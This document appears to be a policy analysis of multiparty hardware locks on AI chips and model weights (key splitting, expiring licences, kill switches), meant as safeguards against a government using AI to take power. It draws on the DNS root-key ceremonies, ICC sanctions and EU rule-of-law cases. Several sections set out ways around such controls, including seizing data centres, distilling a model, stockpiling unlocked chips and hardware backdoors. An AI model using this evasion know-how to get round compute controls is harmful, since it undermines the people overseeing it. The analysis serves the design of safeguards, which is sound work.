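| Action that needs approval | Effect of a refusal | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting stored weights | Nobody can read the stored copy | Encryption and key splitting are in wide use; dividing a leading model's key among countries is a proposal |
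| Starting a large training run | No new model of that size | Design |
| Renewing a chip's operating licence | The chip stops or slows down when the licence expires | Design |

Control over training would not stop a leader from misusing an existing model. Encrypting its weights protects against this only until someone decrypts them, since a copy already running in a data centre he has seized would keep running.

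Expiring licences are the most useful of these proposals against a coup, because they could stop a model that is already running. But with a 30-day licence, whoever seized the data centre could have almost a month to use it. A one-day licence would cut that to a day at most, but a broken connection or an unavailable keyholder could then shut down services that hospitals and banks depend on.

### Plans that involve several countries

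*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) suggested requiring several parties to consent before anyone could unlock compute for a risky training run. It compared this with the codes that prevent a single officer from using a nuclear weapon. Five of its authors worked at OpenAI, so the idea had some support inside a leading AI company. The paper did not settle who would hold the keys, where the keyholders would live or who would appoint them.

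More recent work focuses on the locking device itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out a design for the British research agency ARIA. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) divides the device into two parts. A "guarantee processor" checks an AI chip's activity against a set of rules, and a secure enclosure protects the chip and the processor from tampering. In the stronger version, the processor sits directly in the path of the chip's data. The design would be open source, which matters because governments shouldn't trust a foreign device they can't inspect.

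States could use such devices to check each other's compliance with a treaty. They could also have the devices enforce the treaty's rules automatically and accept new rules only with the required signatures. The keyholders would then be the people or bodies allowed to sign new rules, and the states would have to agree on who they were. The system would also have to deal with the many powerful chips that companies have already installed without the device.

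The most detailed plan for sharing control is *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) had already proposed a single international body with the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI. Forethought's plan follows a commercial model, Intelsat, the international organisation that countries founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network.

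Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty, though its author calls the note work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hold two kinds of technical control:

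- Each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, "if technically feasible". That means six of the nine, so four could refuse. The United States would need five others, while the other eight could decrypt the weights without it.
- Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

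If each leader could use the switches alone, one government could halt the project, although six would have to agree to decrypt the weights. That would be a strong protection against a takeover by the United States, which is the stated purpose. But it would also let any of the nine governments threaten a shutdown to extract concessions on other issues, as Hungary did with its vetoes in the EU.

In these proposals the keyholders are governments, so no separate body appoints them. This protects countries from each other better than it protects citizens from their own government, because an elected leader who turned against the constitution would still control his country's key.

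The voting rules could also let the United States make major decisions alone. It would own 52 per cent of the equity, enough to win every ordinary vote. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or amending the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other founders would together own 15 per cent, and countries that follow the rules would receive 10 per cent. Companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but without voting rights. If they bought all of it and only voting equity counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 per cent, enough to win major decisions too. The note's summary prevents this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the draft treaty at the end omits that requirement.

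According to Forethought, the United States would have several reasons to join, including shared costs and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold the machines and parts that chip factories need. These reasons might persuade the United States to join while it still depends on its partners, but they would be weaker once it had built AGI with their help. The kill switches are meant for that situation.

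### The internet's root key

M-of-n approval across countries already helps protect the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that a computer can check whether the answer it receives is genuine. These signatures form a chain that leads back to a single root key, which ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, manages through an affiliate.

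About four times a year, staff and outside representatives meet to use the key at one of two secure sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. They follow a detailed script, stream the ceremony online and publish the recordings (Davies, *Root KSK Management in 2020*, 2020). Each site has seven outside "crypto officers". The *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN that runs the root, requires three of the seven to activate the device holding the key. Another seven people hold shares for restoring a backup after a disaster, and any five shares are enough.

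IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 14 officers as coming from 13 countries, including Zimbabwe, Chile and Sri Lanka, with only one from the United States. The list may understate how many live in the United States. In April 2020 it would have shown two Americans among the seven officers for Culpeper, but ICANN counted three living in the country, enough to activate the key without anyone living abroad.

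The officers are volunteers chosen by the organisation they watch. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* excludes anyone from ICANN or Verisign, the American company that maintains the root zone. But the officers have less security than a judge would need to count as independent, because the operator can dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony in a year and can retire one who has served for more than five years.

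Five officers could stop a normal ceremony at one site by refusing to attend. The other site has its own seven officers, so a complete boycott would take ten of the 14. It would also be indiscriminate, because the existing signatures would run out within months and computers that check them would then be unable to look up any domain.

The officers cannot veto what the root zone contains, because the root key signs only the zone's set of keys, and Verisign signs the zone itself with a second key. For example, the officers could not stop Verisign from deleting another country's domain if the US government ordered it to.

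The officers' control over the root key is also weaker than the 3-of-7 rule suggests. They take home only the metal keys to safe deposit boxes, and the smart cards that activate the device stay in the boxes. The published policy gives the cards' PIN, 11223344. Davies mentions that staff had drilled open the boxes of two officers who resigned. Anyone who controlled a site, including the government on whose territory both sites stand, could probably drill open the boxes and bypass the officers.

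The designers mainly wanted to stop anyone from using the key unnoticed. If they detected a break-in, they could replace the key. Replacement is normally slow because computers around the world must be updated to trust the new key. ICANN published its latest key in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) by JPRS, which runs Japan's domain registry.

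The pandemic showed how the operator could hold a ceremony without the officers in the room. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) explained that the sites "were expressly designed to allow for staff-only ceremonies" in a disaster. Four officers sent their keys to staff members in the Los Angeles area and followed the April ceremony by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reported that seven people would be on site to produce nine months of signatures instead of three.

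The officers cooperated, and the exception was sensible because a failed ceremony would have disrupted the internet worldwide. But if an AI lock had a similar emergency procedure, a government could bypass foreign keyholders by declaring an emergency.

The US government's 2008 consultation included a stronger option, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, which would have divided the root key among several separate operators, each holding a fragment of the key itself. If enough of the operators had been abroad, nobody could have bypassed them by drilling open boxes in Virginia or California.

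### US sanctions on International Criminal Court officials

A keyholder abroad can still come under pressure from the government she is supposed to check. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people for war crimes and other grave offences. The United States isn't a member and cannot dismiss the court's judges. It objects to the court's investigations of American soldiers in Afghanistan and to its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, because neither the United States nor Israel has accepted the court's jurisdiction.

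The United States sanctioned four International Criminal Court judges in June 2025, according to TRT World's *US slaps sanctions on four ICC judges over Israel, US cases*, and two more judges and two deputy prosecutors that August. In August 2026 it sanctioned the court's Japanese president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer from Senegal, as Associated Press' *US hits ICC president and senior prosecutor with sanctions* (2026) reported.

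The sanctions freeze the officials' assets in the United States. They also forbid American people and companies to give the officials money, goods or services, as Verfassungsblog (2025) explains. Many banks and technology companies are American or depend on the United States, so the sanctions affect much of the officials' daily life in Europe. Beti Hohler, a Slovenian judge, lost her Apple, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal accounts overnight, according to *Life under sanctions*. Microsoft cancelled the chief prosecutor's official e-mail address, according to an agency report in Newsday. Courthouse News reports that some officials also lost accounts at banks outside the United States, and that the prosecutor's former wife had her account frozen by her bank after he transferred money to her.

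The judges say the sanctions will not influence their decisions, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is hard to check, but the sanctions have not removed anyone from the court. The officials' own countries and the Netherlands, which hosts the court, had little to offer in response. The Citizen's *US sanctions ICC president, senior lawyer* reports that Japan called the latest measures "extremely regrettable" and that the Dutch foreign minister invited Akane to discuss further support. Challenges to the sanctions were pending in US federal courts in August 2026, according to SABC News' *US sanctions ICC president, senior legal official*.

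The comparison with AI keyholders is imperfect because the United States never agreed to the ICC's jurisdiction over its soldiers but would presumably have agreed to a shared lock. Still, a government planning to misuse AI might not feel bound by that agreement. Sanctions could not extract a keyholder's key, so the lock would stay closed as long as she refused. But sanctions could drive her to resign or frighten off possible successors. She would also be easier to isolate if she depended on an American company for her e-mail or for the device that stores her key.

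### Outside checks on AI developers in late 2026

The best-known new arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Trump said he would choose who oversees it, so it would be a poor safeguard against misuse by a president.

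Anthropic and OpenAI also promised that month to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The access could help expose secret misuse, but it wouldn't give the evaluators a key.

Foreign public bodies have some influence too. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, The Next Web reported, but the institute has no legal power to stop a release. The European Commission has more authority. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can require a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market and fine the developer if it refuses. An American company would lose European customers if it withdrew a model, but it could still run the model in the United States.

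None of these arrangements gives a foreign body a technical veto. A government that took over a data centre on its own territory would not need a key from anyone abroad to run the models there.

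## What the European record implies for AI keyholders abroad

European bodies usually ruled after a government had acted, and on offices the government physically controlled. Keyholders abroad could stop an act beforehand, because the chips would not run until enough keyholders had approved. They would not need a court to rule first or officials at home to obey.

That advantage depends on a lock that would require several parties to approve a training run, which does not exist even as a prototype. Ansari (2026) assesses 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and rates multiparty approval of training runs "speculative", the lowest of four grades. Nobody has settled who would choose the keyholders or what should happen when one does not respond.

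The European cases can help with both questions, since many were disputes about who held an office and what happened while that was in doubt. The AI proposals mostly borrow from nuclear weapons controls, so applying the European record to them is an inference.

### Where the comparison holds

The clearest difference is that delay would work against the government under a key scheme. The final judgment in András Baka's case came a year after his term would have ended, and until then the government had the court president it wanted. Even the interim order for Poland's Supreme Court, the fastest remedy in the European record, came 15 weeks after the judges had to leave. A keyholder's refusal would take effect at once, or when the current licence ran out, and the government would be without its AI system for as long as the dispute lasted. But an honest government that needed the system to fight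 off a cyberattack would have to wait too.

A keyholder who refuses needs no remedy, because she still has her key. But if the government gets past the lock, other states are in the European Commission's position, demanding that a government undo something it has already done. They may also have less time than the Commission did. Poland and Hungary kept holding elections, and voters eventually removed both governments, but a leader who used AI to seize power might not hold another election.

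Foreign keyholders may be allied with the government they are supposed to restrain. Hungary and Poland protected each other from Article 7 sanctions, and one ally was enough because sanctions first required a unanimous finding by the other member states. Under a key scheme, the number of allies a government needs depends on how many keyholders must agree.

A lock depends less on money than European enforcement does. The Commission could collect Poland's fines only because the EU owed Poland money, whereas refusing a key works equally well against a rich state. But money would affect whether a state accepted the lock and kept it. The United States, which Ansari describes as dominant among the chip-producing states, would need its partners' help least.

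### Four keys at home and three abroad

Suppose seven people hold keys, four at home and three abroad, and the government has captured all four home keys. If the lock requires m approvals, the government needs m − 4 from abroad. At m = 4 it needs none, so the foreign keyholders have no veto.

The table adds two made-up but plausible numbers. Each foreign keyholder has an 80 per cent chance of holding out under pressure, and each of the seven keyholders has a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable at any moment.

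| Approvals required | Foreign approvals the government needs | Foreign refusals that block it | Chance the block holds | Chance that absences stop legitimate use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 7 | 1 | 3 | 51% | 0.4% |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 4% |
| 7 of 7 | 3 | 1 | 99% | 30% |

At m = 5, the scheme has the same weakness as Article 7, because the government needs only one friendly foreign keyholder to reach the threshold. At m = 6, the protection is much better, but any two absent or hostile keyholders can block legitimate use, and at m = 7 any one of them can.

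Several published proposals use the strictest setting. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a rule under which the chips for a large training run start working only once all parties have approved the run. Sastry and colleagues describe the same rule.

Under such a rule, the International Association for Cryptologic Research had to void its 2025 election. Decrypting the results required keys from all three trustees, and one lost his, as Schneier recounts in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The association decided to require only two of the three keys in future, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). That protects against another lost key, but it also lets any two trustees read the votes without the third.

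The table is optimistic in treating each absence and each surrender as independent. In 2020 the pandemic kept many of the internet's root-key officers from travelling at the same time. Davies, who ran the operation, called the worldwide dispersal of roles "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such a disruption. A sanctions campaign could likewise hit all three foreign keyholders at once. Lost keys are easier to guard against. IANA requires holders of its backup shares to prove once a year that they still have them.

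Moving one key abroad strengthens the block with less risk from absences than raising the threshold. With three keys at home, four abroad and m = 5, the government needs two foreign approvals instead of one. The chance that the block holds rises from 51 to 82 per cent, while the risk from absences stays at 0.4 per cent. The obvious objection is that foreigners would then hold most of the keys.

Separate quotas avoid that problem. The lock could require three of the four home keys and two of the three foreign ones. Two foreign refusals would still block the government, as at m = 6, but one person could be missing on each side. Under the same assumptions, the risk from absences falls from about 4 per cent to 2 per cent.

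### Ways around the lock

Hungary removed its data protection supervisor, András Jóri, by abolishing his office and creating another. A government could similarly sideline foreign keyholders without removing them, by making their keys irrelevant.

It might start by seizing the data centre. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks on each chip stop its essential functions unless they have recently received authorisation. Chips have to be off by default because a stop signal might never reach a shielded chip without an internet connection. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

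A seized chip could keep running until its current licence was used up. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests licences for a fixed amount of computing, which would limit how much a seized data centre could do. However, a government could save up unused computing allowance before a coup, so a licence should probably also have an expiry date.

Tampering with hardware is harder for a state to do at scale. According to Ansari, a state with a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but altering thousands this way would be economically implausible. A backdoor added during design or manufacture is the greater danger because it could affect a whole production run.

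Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose extensive tests on a random sample of finished devices, for instance one in 1,000. If inspectors test a share p of all devices and an attacker has compromised n of them, the chance of testing at least one compromised device is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At one in 1,000, that chance is 63 per cent if 1,000 devices are compromised, but only 0.1 per cent if one is. Aarne and Petrie warn that extracting a powerful model may take only one compromised device. Sampling therefore protects much better against a large rogue cluster than against theft of model weights.

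Ansari argues that locks need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, as with international nuclear inspections. That standard is sensible for a treaty whose members have months to respond to a violation, but it is much too weak against a coup, where proof of a broken lock might arrive after the leader has taken power.

The government could also try to take the model out of the locked system. Developers could encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), this is unlikely to withstand physical attacks without substantial hardening. Less conspicuously, the government could use the model during approved use to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation, and then run the smaller model on unlocked machines. Ansari discusses distillation as a way round computing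 thresholds.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes splitting a model between data centres so that inspectors have less computing to monitor. One monitored centre does a small but crucial part of the work, such as a single layer. If that centre were abroad, a government that seized the data centre at home would get only an incomplete model. The split would require a constant cross-border connection, and a capable government might be able to train a replacement for the missing part.

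The last option is a second system without the lock. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could stockpile legal chips that lack the device or secretly make chips without it. They propose registries of chip factories, powerful chips and data centres, and expect national intelligence agencies to look for violations.

In principle, a second system is harder to create than a new office. Hungary's parliament adopted a constitution in five weeks, while a large data centre needs chips, buildings and a lot of electricity. But this difficulty only helps once unlocked chips are scarce. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A government could use unlocked chips throughout those five and a half to eight years.

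The ruling on Jóri relied on the new authority having essentially the same tasks as his office. That reasoning suggests a legal safeguard for an agreement on AI, which could require the existing keyholders to approve any system that replaced a locked one. A government willing to break the agreement could ignore this clause, but it could not claim the new system fell outside the rules.

### Pressure from two governments

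A keyholder who moves abroad escapes one government's police but comes under another's. Her host state can arrest her, change the law on her post or order her to approve a request. A host allied with the restrained government may want her to approve requests, while a rival may want her to refuse them so that it can gain something else.

The EU's experience shows how easily a government can trade its veto. In December 2022 Hungary gave up two vetoes in negotiations that also reduced the amount of its EU funding to be suspended. A host state that controlled a keyholder could trade her approval for concessions in the same way.

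The three foreign keyholders should therefore live in three countries, preferably ones with different interests. If all three lived in one country, its government could supply every approval the home government needed, whatever the threshold. However, countries with different interests may also disagree about legitimate uses.

A government can directly pressure the keyholders who restrain it, even if they live abroad. Judges of the International Criminal Court lost their accounts with American companies because of US sanctions, although they worked in Europe. A keyholder may also have relatives or property in the country she is restraining. Or that country's government may press her host country, which could depend on it for trade or military protection and decide that protecting one official is not worth the dispute.

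Host states could reduce this risk by guaranteeing each keyholder's bank account, pay and residence before any dispute, and by providing equipment that no company in the restrained country can disable. They could also keep the keyholders' names secret, but then the public could not check their independence. These precautions are inferred from the sanctions cases, and none would help much if the host state gave in to pressure.

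### A refusal that needs no court ruling

The AI proposals already include this feature, and the European record strongly supports it. Judges and regulators lost years because nothing happened until a court ruled, and sometimes no action followed the ruling.

The objection is that a keyholder who was mistaken or had been bribed could then stop important work without giving a reason. Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the central banker whom the EU Court returned to his post, was later convicted of bribery. A court or panel outside both countries could review refusals within days while the lock stayed closed. Requiring fewer than all the keyholders to agree would also prevent one dishonest keyholder from stopping everything.

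A wrong refusal would do less harm if the chips slowed down instead of stopping. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* allows for either, and Ansari mentions a scheme in which unlicensed chips fall to 1 per cent of their performance. Hospitals might keep some essential services that way. But at 1 per cent, a data centre with 100,000 chips could still do the work of 1,000 chips at full speed, which could be useful to someone planning a coup.

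### Refusal as the default when a post is disputed

The chip designs treat a missing approval as a refusal. The European cases suggest that the lock should also treat a keyholder's post as refusing, and ignore any approval from it, while her dismissal or her successor's appointment is in dispute. A government would then gain nothing by replacing its home keyholders with loyalists.

In the seven-key example, if the government replaces d of the four home keyholders and captures the rest, it needs m − 4 + d foreign approvals. If m = 5 and it replaces three of them, it needs four foreign approvals, which is impossible because there are only three foreign keyholders. The rule does not help if the government threatens the original keyholders and they stay in their posts.

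The objection is that anyone able to start a dispute could stop the system. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had four disputed seats for months in 2026, and at m = 6, two disputed seats would be enough to stop the system. Deputies would reduce this problem. When Latvia barred its central bank governor from his duties, the EU Court let him appoint a substitute while the case continued. Keyholders' deputies should be approved in advance, because people will also dispute an appointment made during the crisis.

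### Appointment and removal outside the home government's hands

Capture often began with appointments, so the home government should not be able to choose or dismiss the keyholders on its own. The Strasbourg Court is a usable model because governments nominate its judges but neither choose nor remove them.

States may see such an arrangement as foreign rule. Ansari says that the main objection to remotely disabling chips is political rather than technical, and that no detailed designs yet exist for sharing this power among countries. A government would be more likely to agree if its partners accepted the same controls on their own systems.

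Keyholders' independence also needs a limit. In Hungary, secure terms protected loyalists as well as honest judges, and a keyholder whom a government has bribed or threatened should not be able to keep her key for years. An outside court could suspend her on evidence of serious misconduct, which the EU Court required in the Latvian case, and remove her after a full hearing. While she was suspended, her key would count as a refusal, so a mistaken suspension would make the system harder to use rather than easier.

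A procedure for removing keyholders can itself become a means of capture. Removing a keyholder requires changing the lock's list of valid keys, and whoever controls that list controls the lock. Petrie and colleagues note that the power to update the rules on a chip could belong to anyone from its owner to "a quorum of states". The European record supports requiring a quorum, with at least as many foreign approvals as are needed to run the model. Otherwise a government could replace the list of keys and then approve its own request.

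### No unanimity among states

Under Article 7, the unanimity requirement protected the accused government. In a key scheme, requiring unanimous approval to use an AI system has the opposite effect, because a single state can restrain all the others. That state can also demand concessions in return for its approval.

Neither result is acceptable, but they call for different rules. Approving use should take a high threshold that can still be met if at least one keyholder refuses, similar to the two-thirds rule that Forethought proposes for decrypting a model's weights. Deciding that a state has bypassed the lock, or that a keyholder must be removed, should take fewer votes, and the accused state should not vote. This second rule is an inference from Article 7.

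A powerful state will object that its partners could outvote it on matters vital to its security. That is a reasonable objection, and one reason to limit the votes to a short list of decisions. The state could also leave the agreement and no longer be bound by the votes, but it should not be able to take the unlocked model with it.

### Penalties fixed in advance

Agreeing on a penalty before anyone breaks the rules would leave less room for the kind of bargaining that reduced Hungary's suspension in 2022. Under Forethought's plan, a country that trains advanced models outside the project would lose its cheap access to the project's models, its equity share and its trade in AI products.

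A fixed penalty can be too harsh for a technical fault and too mild for a coup. It can also discourage partial compliance, which was a drawback of Poland's daily fine. A scale with a few levels would be better, and the outside court would decide which level applied.

Governments would still have to carry out the penalty, and banning trade with a large economy would hurt their own companies. One alternative is to withhold authorisation from the offender's chips, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes for diverted chips. This would not need a trade ban, but it works only on chips whose locks the offending government has not yet broken.
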